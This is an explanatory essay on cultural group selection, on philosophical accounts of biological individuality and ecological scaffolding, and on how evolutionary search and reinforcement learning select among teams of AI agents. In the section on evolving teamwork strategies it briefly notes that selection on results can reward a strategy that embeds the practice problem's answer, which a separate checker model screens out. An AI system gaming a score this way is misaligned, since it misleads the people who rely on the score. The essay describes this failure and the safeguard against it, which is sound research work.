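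In 2007 Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi simulated how altruism and war might evolve together. The simulated people could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruists helped their group to their own disadvantage, while hostile people missed the gains from peaceful contact with outsiders. Neither altruism nor hostility did well alone, but the combination, called *parochial altruism*, could spread because groups with many hostile altruists won wars and took over territory. Populations tended to settle into one of two states: mostly selfish and tolerant with little war, or mostly altruistic and hostile with frequent war.

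The groups in this model had only a few dozen members, so the model can't explain armies of thousands. Competition between groups also doesn't always reward hostility. A group that gains members through migration or imitation benefits from norms that outsiders find attractive. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* describes a related prediction that norms for war should be more common along sharp cultural boundaries, and peace more common along weak ones. This prediction may not apply to other apes, since neighbouring groups of bonobos can prefer different prey and still tolerate each other.

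### How fast could norms spread?

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out. The rates ranged from about 2% to 31% per generation. A group could count as extinct even if most of its members survived and joined other groups. At these rates, a beneficial norm could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years.

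A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that 20% of groups without a norm die out in each generation, groups with the norm never do, and the surviving groups of each kind replace the lost groups in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then rises by a quarter per generation. The norm spreads from 1% of groups to 90% in about 30 generations, or roughly 760 years.

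This could explain slow changes such as the growth of larger societies, but not norms that change within a lifetime. It also assumes that the norm determines which groups survive. The New Guinea records show that groups died out, but not whether their norms were the reason.

In 2013, Peter Turchin and colleagues tested the effect of war on a larger scale by simulating the spread of large states across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In their model, costly institutions that hold large societies together spread mainly through war, which is more intense where chariots and cavalry have arrived and less intense in rugged country. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. A version without the spread of military technology explained only 16%.

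This is strong evidence that military technology and terrain influenced where states formed. The evidence about cooperation is weaker, because the researchers compared the model with maps of states, not with records of norms. Cavalry could have helped rulers conquer large territories even if their subjects were no more cooperative than anyone else.

### What do Kenyan herders think they owe to strangers?

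If cultural group selection shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups. Handley and Mathew tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four ethnic groups in northern Kenya that compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 norms about matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help a stranger, for instance by sharing a well, or avoid harming one. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, depending on the participant.

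Cultural differences were small between clans and between territorial sections of the Turkana (F = 0.002 to 0.058), and larger between ethnic groups. When F rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability that a participant would endorse cooperation fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, while geographic distance had no significant effect.

But distance and cultural difference were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. The analysis also had only a handful of distinct values of F, because almost everyone who judged a stranger from another ethnic group got the same average value. Much of the result may therefore reflect herders favouring their own ethnic group, which many theories predict. The Rendille were an exception, endorsing cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan. They are fewer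 and militarily weaker than the Samburu, and Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have shaped this norm deliberately.

Turkana norms forbid raids on almost a million other Turkana but encourage raids on other ethnic groups. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. If people simply adopted the norms that served them best, one might expect the ban to cover neighbouring groups too. Cultural group selection can explain why it stops at the ethnic boundary, but so can mistrust, because a group that stops raiding while its neighbours continue is left exposed.

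### Does reciprocity need help from group competition?

Efferson and colleagues tested reciprocity and competition between groups, separately and together, in simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 people each. People played a game in pairs. The first player could give any part of an endowment to the second, who could then give something back, and every gift doubled in value. If both players started with one unit and gave everything, each ended with two units, but a player who kept everything while the other gave everything ended with three.

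The modellers ran 50 populations under each of 936 combinations of conditions. Repeated games alone did not sustain cooperation. At first, selection favoured players who gave generously and responded to each gift with a larger one. Once nearly everyone gave the maximum, it hardly mattered how much more a player gave in response to a small gift, so this trait drifted. The drift allowed an intermediate strategy to spread, in which players gave more than stingy partners but less than generous ones. Players who always gave less than they received then replaced them, and giving collapsed. Cooperation survived only when the modellers ruled out the intermediate strategy. Raising the number of games per pair from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped.

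Competition between groups also failed in most conditions. It worked only when migration was low, the richer group was very likely to win, and people migrated before they played. If they migrated between playing and competing, they took the gains from cooperation to other groups.

When Efferson and colleagues combined the two mechanisms, cooperation often evolved where neither mechanism had produced it alone. Only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups, but this was enough for competition to favour the groups in which generous reciprocity had survived. Players became generous towards their own group and stingy towards other groups.

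Members of two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, then played a one-off version of the game. The groups lived about 30 km apart and had no memory of fighting each other. Each player received five kina, roughly half a high daily wage for a labourer. The odds of a larger first gift were about six times as high when the partner came from the player's own group. Second players tended to raise the level of giving with their own group and lower it with outsiders, and only the combined model reliably predicted this.

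These results make it harder to assume that reciprocity explains human cooperation unless group selection explains it better. But one experiment with two groups can't establish how human psychology evolved. The models also don't specify what counts as competition between groups, which could be a war or one culture displacing another.

### What do the critics say?

One rival explanation is that human psychology evolved in small groups, where most people who met could meet again. People may therefore treat even a stranger as a future partner. The simulations of repeated games weaken this explanation, since cooperation collapsed even when the same partners met 1,000 times. Another is that warriors fight out of self-interest. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* cites models of hunter-gatherer and chimpanzee raids that have succeeded with this assumption. Turkana warriors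 do have personal reasons to fight, because their age-mates beat and fine cowards. Self-interest can therefore explain why a man joins a raid, but competition between groups may still explain why his group punishes those who hold back.

Laboratory games can't easily show whether competition between groups made humans cooperative. According to *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, we would expect people to behave differently when a rival group is present only if selection worked through direct contests, rather than through growth or imitation. Even a strong response to rivals could be a response to incentives, as in the public goods games described earlier. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, comment on evidence that a fixed target with no rival can increase cooperation as much as competition does.

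Some critics doubt that cultures form distinct groups. If customs change gradually across a landscape, two distant places will differ greatly even though no boundary separates them, and selection between groups would have less scope. Carlos Santana and colleagues objected in 2016 that defeated or struggling groups usually adopt only some of the winners' traits. When people blend a new religion with an old one, for example, cultural group selection may not explain which parts they keep.

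In 2012, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected more broadly that societies do not copy themselves as genes do, and that their leaders often design new institutions, whereas genetic mutations are random. He concluded that calling a society's success "group selection" adds nothing to an ordinary historical account.

But Lewontin's conditions don't require gene-like copies, and Richerson et al. (2003) apply the term to any heritable variation above the individual. Proponents also point to evidence that cultures inherit much of their structure. In Austronesian-speaking societies, for instance, political complexity has tended to rise and fall in small steps along the branches of the language family tree.

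Pinker seems right that calling a single event, such as the fall of a kingdom, "group selection" does not help to explain it. The term is more useful when it leads to a prediction that ordinary history would not, such as where a ban on raiding would stop applying. Few such predictions have been tested so far. The evidence that culture meets the conditions for group selection is much better than the evidence that group selection produced any particular norm.

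### Who built the scaffold?

Geography comes closest to an ecological scaffold for human groups. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early and lasting unification to a large core of fertile land in the north, whereas mountains and other barriers divide Europe's productive land among many states. Such barriers separate human groups much as the edges of patches separate groups of cells. War breaks up some groups and makes room for others. But people choose whether to fight, so war is only partly an outside force.

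People maintain many of the boundaries between groups themselves. In the four Kenyan ethnic groups, clan members marry outside their clan, so women move between clans in every generation. Once the husband's family has paid the bride price, the wife takes on his clan and ethnic identity, so group membership stays clear even though genes mix. Similarly, captives of the Comanche in North America, or their children, became Comanche within a generation or two. Dialect, dress and religion also mark membership and help newcomers tell whose customs to copy.

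These institutions belong to the groups themselves, so they resemble endogenization more than a scaffold imposed from outside. But they don't always keep up with growth. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many societies shrank because they failed to develop new institutions for governing a larger area or to adapt when conditions changed.

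## Are externally supported groups real individuals?

An ethnic group in Kenya maintains its own boundary through rules about marriage and membership, whereas nine hens form a group because a breeder put them in the same cage. Selection can act on both groups, but philosophers of biology disagree about whether both could count as *individuals*, which here means things that can take part in natural selection in their own right. A bacterium and an oak tree clearly qualify. The dispute is about groups that vary, reproduce and pass on traits only because of something outside them.

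### Three grades

Lewontin's conditions can't settle the question because almost any set of organisms meets them. Suppose someone lists 1,000 moths and divides the list into tens. Some tens will have darker wings on average than others. If dark moths survive better, the darker tens will leave more offspring, and those offspring will tend to be dark too. Yet the tens exist only on paper. Bourrat therefore asks what gives a group its Darwinian properties, and distinguishes three grades:

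| Grade | Source of the group's variation, reproduction and heredity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Darwinian | An observer's decision to treat some particles as a group | Moths grouped on a list |
| Darwinian-like | Mechanisms outside the group | Cells in a patch |
| Darwinian | Mechanisms inside the group, which let it withstand some disturbance | An animal |

Bourrat considers a transition in individuality complete only when particles that once lived freely have formed collectives of the Darwinian grade. The grades apply to properties, so a group can be further along in one respect than in another. In the droplet model of community heredity, for example, interactions between cells came to restore a droplet's colour, but new droplets still depended on externally imposed sampling.

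### What is missing from a herd of deer?

Williams's herds of deer show why grouping alone is not enough. Suppose 90% of fast deer and 50% of slow deer escape predators. If one herd of 100 is 80% fast and another is 20% fast, 82 deer survive in the first and 58 in the second. The share of fast deer in the whole population rises from 50% to 64%, exactly as it would if both herds had been half fast, so the difference in survival is not evidence that selection favours fast herds. In the earlier example of cooperators and defectors, by contrast, giving the groups the same mix changed the result from 56.7% cooperators to 41.7%.

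The philosopher Samir Okasha calls the success of fast herds a *cross-level by-product*, meaning a pattern among groups that comes entirely from what happens to their members. A biologist can test for one by moving members between groups and seeing whether those members' success changes.

Bourrat then changes the example so that grass grows in scattered patches, each patch feeds one herd, and the deer gather only because of the grass. The grass keeps these herds apart, so they are not just an observer's grouping. But a deer's chance of escape still depends only on its own speed. Bourrat concludes that such a herd is Darwinian-like at best, and that an outside boundary does not make a group an individual.

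### Must an individual support itself?

Bourrat's case against counting scaffolded groups as individuals can be set out as three premises:

1. An individual owes its Darwinian properties to its own mechanisms.
2. The groups of cells in the patch model owe theirs to the patches and the dispersal.
3. If the patches disappear, so do those properties.

The properties' disappearance is evidence that they came from the patches. Bourrat also treats it as direct evidence against the groups being individuals, because he thinks an individual should be able to withstand some changes in its environment.

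The properties do disappear in the original patch model once the scaffold is removed, though some later models suggest that group traits can outlast it. But a trout also stops reproducing when its stream dries up, and nobody concludes that it was never an individual. The difference is that the trout's cells die with it, whereas cells from a patch can live without the group, and fast-growing ones do better than before. Bourrat treats resilience as a matter of degree, so an entity that can withstand a wider range of disturbances is more of an individual. Parasites are a problem for this view, because an adult tapeworm can survive in far fewer places than a rat but doesn't seem to be less of an individual.

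The claim that the groups owe their properties to the patches is also mostly right. The philosopher David Lewis held that a property is *intrinsic* if any perfect duplicate of the thing would have it too. Exact copies of the cells from one patch would not form a separate group in a stirred flask, so the group's separateness is not intrinsic to the cells.

The line is harder to draw when cells build part of their surroundings. Bourrat and colleagues point out that the matrix between an animal's cells lies outside every cell but is part of the animal. Mollusc shells may have a similar history. According to one disputed hypothesis, they began as a by-product of removing excess calcium from cells and only later protected the animal from predators.

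The weakest premise is that an individual must owe its Darwinian properties to its own mechanisms. Bourrat supports it partly with the example of deer gathered by grass. The example shows that an outside boundary is not enough, because the deer in the herd don't affect one another's success. It doesn't show that this effect must come from inside the group. In the patch model, shared food provides it from outside, as Bourrat accepts. His premise therefore rests on the demand for resilience.

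Viruses are a difficult case for the same premise. In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called them *scaffolded reproducers* because they rely on a host cell's machinery to copy themselves. Few biologists doubt that viruses evolve by natural selection. Bourrat could reply that a virus's genes cause the host cell to make more viruses, while nothing in the patch model's cells causes the tide to carry them. This difference is real, but the reply weakens the requirement, because an individual would then need only some control over the machinery that reproduces it and would not have to contain that machinery.

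The philosopher Kim Sterelny offers a better argument for internal mechanisms. If the environment strongly affects how an entity develops, its offspring will resemble it less reliably, and selection will have more trouble building up complex traits over many generations. If Sterelny is right, groups that control their own development should be able to accumulate more adaptations, which is a prediction rather than a matter of definition. But his argument does not rule out every scaffold, since a patch that always admits exactly one founder can make inheritance very reliable.

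### Can the mechanisms lie in the environment?

Biologists have defined the organism in at least fifteen ways, for example by its single-celled beginning, its immune system or its separate germ line. Clarke (2013) argues in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* that many of these features matter because of how they affect natural selection. Some are *policing mechanisms*, which limit selection among the parts of an object. A single-celled beginning, or bottleneck, does this by making the parts alike. Others are *demarcation mechanisms*, which increase or maintain the object's capacity to undergo selection against other objects. Examples are a skin, which prevents mixing, and sexual reproduction, which makes offspring differ from one another.

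Clarke defines an individual as anything with both kinds of mechanism. Policing alone is not enough. A human muscle cell has little conflict among its parts, but the body has suppressed the cell's capacity to evolve independently, so biologists don't need to count muscle cells to understand human evolution.

In a footnote, Clarke leaves open whether the mechanisms must lie inside the individual or can lie in the environment, especially early in a transition, "so long as they are stable enough that their effect is heritable". The patch model fits this description, because the gaps between patches demarcate the groups and the single founder limits selection within each one. The deer that gather around grass do not qualify, because nothing limits selection within a herd.

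Bourrat doubts that outside conditions could stay stable enough unless something inside the group controlled them, which would make the mechanism partly internal. Tides seem to be a counterexample, since their regularity doesn't depend on the cells they carry.

Clarke later changed her view, arguing in 2016 that individuality "ought to be intrinsic", because otherwise it would depend on population size, the environment and luck, which have nothing to do with the unit itself. Unwin Holzapfel (2024), in *Biological Individuality Is Not Necessarily an Intrinsic Property*, defends Clarke's earlier suggestion with two borderline cases.

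In one experiment, Brockhurst, Buckling and Gardner grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form mats. At regular intervals, they discarded 99.9% of each population and moved the rest to a fresh vial. Mat-formers were most common when the intervals were intermediate. With very frequent transfers, the bacteria never became dense enough to benefit from making a mat, and with rare ones, mutants that made no cellulose took over. Unwin Holzapfel argues that the transfers policed the mats from outside by reducing each population to a few cells, from which it regrew.

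The other case is yeast that grows in branching clusters. Proteins from dead cells can glue many clusters together into a larger aggregate. When experimenters exposed the clusters to hydrogen peroxide, which induces cell death, aggregates formed earlier and more often. Since the yeast has its own program for cell death, Unwin Holzapfel calls this a *scaffolded mechanism*, an internal mechanism that something outside supports. An *external mechanism* would work without an internal one, as might happen if something in the environment killed the cells directly and left their proteins behind. That last example is hypothetical, so the argument depends mostly on the mats.

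The mats only partly support this claim. A vial can hold a billion bacteria, and discarding 99.9% of them would leave a million, which is a wide bottleneck. The timing of the disturbances clearly affected cooperation, but part of the effect may have come from changes in density rather than a loss of variation. And the vials, not the disturbances, separate one mat from another.

One could also object that the disturbances cause the mats' individuality but are not part of it. Philosophers similarly dispute whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory or only an aid to it. Unwin Holzapfel replies that the disturbances do not help any policing mechanism inside the mat, so they must be the policing mechanism. If so, two physically identical mats could differ in individuality because only one lives where disturbances occur. This sounds odd, but fitness also depends on surroundings. A dark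 moth may be fitter than a pale one on sooty bark and less fit on clean bark.

### What kind of cause is a scaffold?

If anything that helps a process counts as a scaffold, the word means little more than "cause". Philosophers on the team that simulated altruistic microbes have proposed a narrower meaning, drawn partly from developmental psychology. An adult who helps a child cross a road is a scaffold in this sense. The adult calms the child, who would otherwise probably fail, and over many crossings the child learns to read the signs and watch the traffic. If the adult leaves too early, the child may not learn to cross alone.

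On this account, a scaffold is a set of conditions outside a system that makes an otherwise unlikely outcome more likely. The scaffold keeps interacting with the system rather than triggering the outcome once, and the system gains new capacities as a result. A scaffold often has several parts that must fit together. In the patch model, for example, the best dispersal time depends on how much food each patch contains and how fast the cells consume it.

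A scaffold can work by making an intermediate step more likely. Suppose cooperation evolves half the time if cells first form separate groups, but only 1% of the time if they do not. If patches raise the chance of separate groups from 2% to 80%, the chance of cooperation rises from about 2% to about 40%:

without patches: (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.02

with patches: (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.40

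Veit (2021), in *Scaffolding Natural Selection*, also wants to turn the metaphor into a scientific concept, but adds a stricter condition. A scaffold must eventually vanish or become part of the system, while the property it supported becomes internal. By this definition, the patches in the original model are not a scaffold, because the cells never evolve anything to replace them. The definition is also too broad, since a sperm that fertilises an egg might satisfy it. It seems better to use "scaffold" for the support and "endogenization" for what may happen later.

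Most of these accounts treat the scaffold as fixed. *Modeling Scaffolded Development into the Adjacent Possible Environment* instead proposes modelling scaffolds as developing organisms, like the systems they support. This suits living scaffolds, such as a rabbit that carries a virus, better than inanimate ones, such as a glass vial.

### Internalism and externalism

Suppose 100 cells form a ball. An *internalist* explanation might be that they stick to one another equally on all sides, and an *externalist* one that they grew inside a round cavity. Bourrat and colleagues use an example like this to show that the two approaches treat different causes as making the difference. When a mutation stops yeast cells from separating, the internal change comes first and selection on clusters follows. In the patch model, the environment comes first, and mutations for slow growth spread in response.

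Michod's theory of *fitness transfer*, a prominent internalist account, holds that cells give up their fitness during a transition and the group acquires it. Bourrat objects that cells in a body still divide, so their fitness is not zero. Defenders reply that the theory compares a cell's fitness in the group with the fitness it would have alone. Bourrat points out that, on that reading, nothing literally moves from the cell to the group.

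Natural selection is usually an externalist explanation because it attributes an organism's traits to the demands of its environment. Veit observes that accounts of transitions have nevertheless relied mostly on interactions among the parts, and hopes that scaffolding will let natural selection explain how its own conditions arose. That seems slightly too optimistic, because selection can improve groups once patches have separated them, but geography explains why the patches existed.

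Clarke's solution to the circularity problem has the same structure, with a mutation in place of geography. Cells become slightly sticky by chance and form loose clumps. Selection among clumps is weak at first, but it can favour traits that hold the clumps together better, which strengthens that selection. This works because Clarke allows degrees of individuality, so a clump does not need all the mechanisms of an animal before selection can act on it.

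Neither view of how groups originate determines what counts as an individual. Bourrat, for example, holds that external conditions can start a transition, but that it is not complete without internal mechanisms.

### Hens, soil, firms and mats

| Group | What separates it from others | What limits selection inside it | What might remain without outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage of hens | The cage | The breeder, who keeps or rejects whole families | Gentler hens, at least for a while |
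| Selected soil community | The pot | Very little | Microbes that mix with other soil |
| Firm | Property law, contracts and its own routines | Managers and shared rules, to some extent | Probably some partnerships and family businesses |
| Bacterial mat lineage | The vials | The single colony that founds each mat | Mats that form and collapse, without a reliable cycle |

The hens pass the by-product test easily, because a hen's survival depends on whether its cage-mates peck it. On Clarke's 2013 account, each cage group might have a small degree of individuality while the breeding programme lasts, and on Bourrat's account the groups are Darwinian-like. The inherited gentleness is a trait of the individual hens, so it could persist after the cages are gone without making any group of hens an individual.

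The soil community has the weakest claim, because its species compete freely and its offspring may differ from it in composition. Its function could still be heritable. Unwin Holzapfel reports that the philosopher Makmiller Pedroso has argued that bacterial films on teeth can still cause decay when some of their species are missing. An experimenter would have to measure whether this happens in a soil community.

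A firm does more to maintain itself than the other three. It hires replacements, enforces its rules and can survive the loss of a large customer, which makes much of its heredity internal. Its weak point is reproduction, though Clarke suggests that something simpler might be enough, such as growth with a tendency to split at a certain size. A company that regularly produces spin-offs would come close to this, unlike one that only grows.

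The mat lineages are the most mixed case. Their cells make their own glue, and those of line 17 evolved a genetic switch, but experimenters still have to start new mats. Bourrat would therefore call the lineages Darwinian-like in reproduction, even though part of their heredity has become internal. Under Clarke's earlier account, they can be individuals to some degree, but under her later one, only what the cells do for themselves could count toward their individuality.

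The accounts agree more than these labels suggest. None of them classifies the soil community as a clear individual, and all are compatible with selection acting on all four groups. They also suggest that the hens, the soil and the mats would lose most of their group-level properties if people stopped maintaining them.

### Which disagreements are only about words?

Bourrat's view and Clarke's 2013 view lead to different descriptions of the patch model but the same predictions about it, both while the patches last and afterwards. No experiment could show which view is right about whether to call the groups "individuals", so this disagreement is verbal, and so is most of the dispute over whether a scaffold must be temporary.

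The choice of what to count, however, can change a prediction. Clarke gives the example of aphids, which clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually once, at the end of the season. If only sexual reproduction creates a new individual, all the insects in a clone are parts of one scattered individual, but if each single-celled beginning creates one, every insect counts. Suppose all the insects in a clone carry one version of a gene in spring, but a fitter mutant version reaches 80% by autumn. A biologist who counts only whole clones, and assumes that no selection happens inside them, will expect next year's aphids to carry mostly the old version, even though only a fifth of their potential parents still have it.

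Clarke advises counting at every level where selection is strong enough to matter. At Intel, that would include products as well as the firm.

An experiment could also distinguish Unwin Holzapfel's external mechanisms from scaffolded ones. If a disturbance supports a policing mechanism inside the mat, disabling that mechanism should let cheats spread even though the disturbance continues. If the disturbance suppresses cheats by itself, disabling any internal mechanism should not have this effect.

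## What already selects on groups of AI agents?

A team of AI agents is usually a separate group for the same reason as a cage of hens: somebody set it up that way. A typical team runs several copies of a language model. Each copy has a *prompt*, the standing instructions that give it a role, and the copies exchange messages and files as they work. The developer decides what the team can reach, how much computing it may use and whether it will run again. Most parts of an ecological scaffold therefore have a counterpart in AI practice, though none is exact. (In the table, weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

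| Part of the scaffold | Counterpart in AI practice | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A team's isolated workspace | Teams often share a model, tools or files |
| Food in the patch | The team's budget of money or computing time | Whatever a team leaves unspent usually goes back to the operator |
| Second timescale | The evaluation or contract period | The agents need not reproduce during it |
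| Reproduction | Copying a team's weights, prompts, memories or organization | A developer can copy one of these alone, or combine parts of several teams |
| Death | Discontinuation | A developer can restart the team from saved files |

The most important difference is probably the lack of births inside a team. Cells in a patch divide many times before they disperse, but an AI team can finish a contract with its original members. Selection can then act within the team only if agents launch further agents or copy one another's notes.

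An AI team that leaves part of its budget unused gains nothing if the operator takes it back, whereas a slow-growing cell leaves food for its descendants. The operator can still reward teams for using less by including budget use in the score.

Three processes now shape AI teams, but only some select between groups. Training on a shared reward adjusts the weights of a single team. Evolutionary search tries many versions of a team, copies some and drops the rest. In the market, customers and developers keep some agent systems and retire others.

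### Who earned the team's reward?

In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries actions, and training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. When developers train a team this way, they often give every member the same reward, such as 1 if the team's software passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A member that leaves the work to its teammates therefore scores no higher than they do, and gains nothing like the extra offspring a defector can have in a biological group.

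But a shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed. This *credit assignment problem* gets worse as the team grows. Suppose each of n agents has an even chance of doing its part well, independently of the others, and the reward is the number of parts done well. One agent accounts for only 1/n of the variation in the reward. Its success adds 1, while its teammates' combined contribution has a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, which is 1 in a team of five and 5 in a team of 101.

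An agent can learn from this reward only by averaging over many trials. For the difference between doing well and doing badly to be twice its standard error, the agent needs 2(n − 1) trials of each kind, which is 8 in the team of five and 200 in the team of 101. Dividing the reward by the number of agents doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made:

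difference reward = team's reward − reward the team would have had without the agent's contribution

In the example, this subtraction removes all the noise from teammates. The difference reward resembles the total effect T of a hen in breeding theory, because it includes an agent's effect on its teammates' results as well as its own. But somebody has to find out what would have happened otherwise, which can mean rerunning the whole task for every agent. The method also misjudges duplicated work. If two agents find the same fault in a program, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero.

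The problem is smaller when all the agents share their weights and do the same job. Each update then changes every member, and the team's reward reflects the behaviour of a single network. In the example, signal and noise would both grow in proportion to n, so larger teams would no longer need more trials. Housing hens with their sisters helped breeders for a similar reason. But the problem returns when agents have different roles, because an update that helps the programmer may be useless to the tester.

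Some training looks more like selection between groups. A common way to train a language model is to have it attempt the same task several times and reinforce whatever it did in the above-average attempts. When a team is trained this way, each attempt is a run by the whole team. But all the runs come from the same weights, and training adjusts those weights without copying any run, so there are no parent or offspring teams.

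### Is learning a form of selection?

Mathematically, learning and selection can be identical. The *replicator equation* describes how types of organism or agent become more or less common in a population:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies this equation to three types of language-model agent with different objectives, using the payoffs they earned against one another as fitness.

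Now consider one network that chooses between actions. It stores a number θ_a for each action a, and chooses that action with probability

π_a = e^(θ_a) / (sum of e^(θ_b) over all actions b)

This rule is a *softmax policy*. Let Q_a be the expected reward for action a, and let Q̄ be the average reward, weighted by how often the network chooses each action. The ordinary *policy gradient* changes the stored numbers in the direction that raises Q̄ fastest:

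dθ_a/dt = π_a(Q_a − Q̄)

The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the stored numbers. This removes the factor π_a:

dθ_a/dt = Q_a − Q̄

It follows from the softmax rule that each probability changes at the rate

dπ_a/dt = π_a × (dθ_a/dt − the average of dθ_b/dt over all actions)

The average in this expression is zero, because rewards above and below Q̄ cancel. Substituting the natural gradient therefore gives

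dπ_a/dt = π_a(Q_a − Q̄)

This is the replicator equation, with an action's probability in place of a type's share of the population and reward in place of fitness.

The match depends on the method of learning. If the better of two actions starts with a 1% chance of being chosen, the ordinary gradient raises that chance about 50 times more slowly than the natural gradient at the same learning rate. The match also depends on the network storing a separate number for each action. In a large language model, the same weights affect many actions, so reinforcing one action changes others as well.

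Nothing reproduces in this process. An action becomes more common only because the network chooses it more often. In a team, each agent's network has its own equation, in which Q_a depends on what the teammates currently do. The team itself has no such equation, because there are no other teams for it to outcompete. Training on a shared reward can therefore produce cooperation without selection between groups.

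### What differs between identical copies?

Copies of a model start with the same weights, and copying software doesn't introduce occasional mutations the way copying DNA does. A team of copies is therefore even more uniform than a patch founded by one cell. If one copy tends to shirk in some situation, they all do, so selection within the team has no inherited differences in the weights to act on.

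Agents inherit more than weights, however. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, memory files and configurations that agents can pass to descendants, with edits to them acting as mutations. Pretraining, the first and most general stage of a model's training, gives every generation the same starting point. Agents can also save *skills*, written procedures for later use. Two copies of a model that start with the same instructions may have different notes about what works a month later, and whoever starts a new agent can choose which copy's notes to give it.

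*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured how far selection can go when it acts only on prompts. Twenty agents at a time, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 unit for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third condition, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random, much as Wade did with some of his beetles.

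| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents never learned the rules of their market or how well they had done, so they could not have planned this outcome. Selection produced it by removing prompts. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

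Accuracy seems to have risen in the random line as well, though not by a statistically significant amount. The model that reworded the prompts may have tended to ask for more careful work, so some of the improvement under fines could come from biased mutation. That bias can't explain the fall in accuracy under token charges, because it would have raised accuracy. That market had no charge for mistakes, and accuracy fell because agents that write out fewer steps make more of them.

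These agents worked alone, so the experiment does not show selection on groups. It does show that selection can occur among agents with identical weights. Selection could also occur inside a team whose members copy one another's notes. A note might spread because it is easy to copy rather than because it helps the team.

### Copying and dropping whole teams

Researchers were evolving teams of artificial agents well before language models. In 2009 Markus Waibel, Laurent Keller and Dario Floreano simulated foraging robots, comparing teams of identical robots with mixed teams, and selection of whole teams with selection of individual robots. The best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required. In 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues had agents learn how to act during games, while a reward function shared by the members of a group evolved more slowly, according to the group's total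 score.

The system in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) comes close to group selection. It evolves a *teamwork strategy*, which specifies the team's roles, the phases of its discussion and how it settles on an answer. In the starting strategy, members solve a problem separately, debate for two rounds and take a majority vote. One member then studies the records of earlier attempts, picks a strategy to build on and changes part of it. The full team tries the new strategy, and the result goes into an archive that supplies later strategies to build on.

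The strategy belongs to the whole team, and the team's result determines whether the strategy has descendants. The members don't need to change. A copied strategy starts with the same roles every time, which avoids the trouble that breeders of microbial communities have with species that grow at different rates. But a familiar weakness of selecting on results is that it rewards anything that improves the score. A strategy that contained the answer to its practice problem would score very well, so a separate copy of the model checks each candidate and excludes any that contain the answer.

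Other systems use the language of group evolution more loosely. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe a group of agents as the "fundamental unit of evolution". Each of their agents is an agent framework that can rewrite its own code. In every round, the system picks two parents, both parents read the records of each other's changes and failures, and each produces a modified version of itself. The system ranks possible parents by

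score = success rate × √novelty

where novelty measures how different an agent's solved tasks are from those of the four agents most like it. An agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.30, so it ranks above one with 60% and 0.16, which scores 0.24.

After 60 agents, the best one solved 71.0% of the real software faults in SWE-benchVerified. A method that kept lineages separate reached 56.7% with the same number of agents. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3% respectively. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified had drawn on 17 earlier agents, while the best from the separate-lineage method had drawn on nine.

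These differences are large, but selection between groups did not produce them. The system scores agents one at a time, and each pair breaks up after a single round, so no pair has its own success rate or descendants that resemble it as a pair. The experiment is better evidence for sharing information between lineages, which resembles bacteria exchanging genes more than a breeder choosing communities.

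### One team after another

*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the population with a single line of descent. A supervising agent watches a team, works out why its progress has stalled and designs a successor team with different roles. The successor inherits a shared set of files, including the program so far, a list of lessons and the supervisor's reasons for earlier changes.

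The main test was to write a fast program for one step in running the language model DeepSeek-V3 on a graphics chip. With the same budget, the better of two runs with changing teams reached 0.74 times the speed of an expert-written program, and a single coding agent reached 0.51. A team with four fixed roles reached 0.31 in its only run, though elsewhere in the paper Cao and colleagues put it at 55% of expert performance. With a larger budget, the changing teams eventually reached 1.21 times the speed of the expert-written program.

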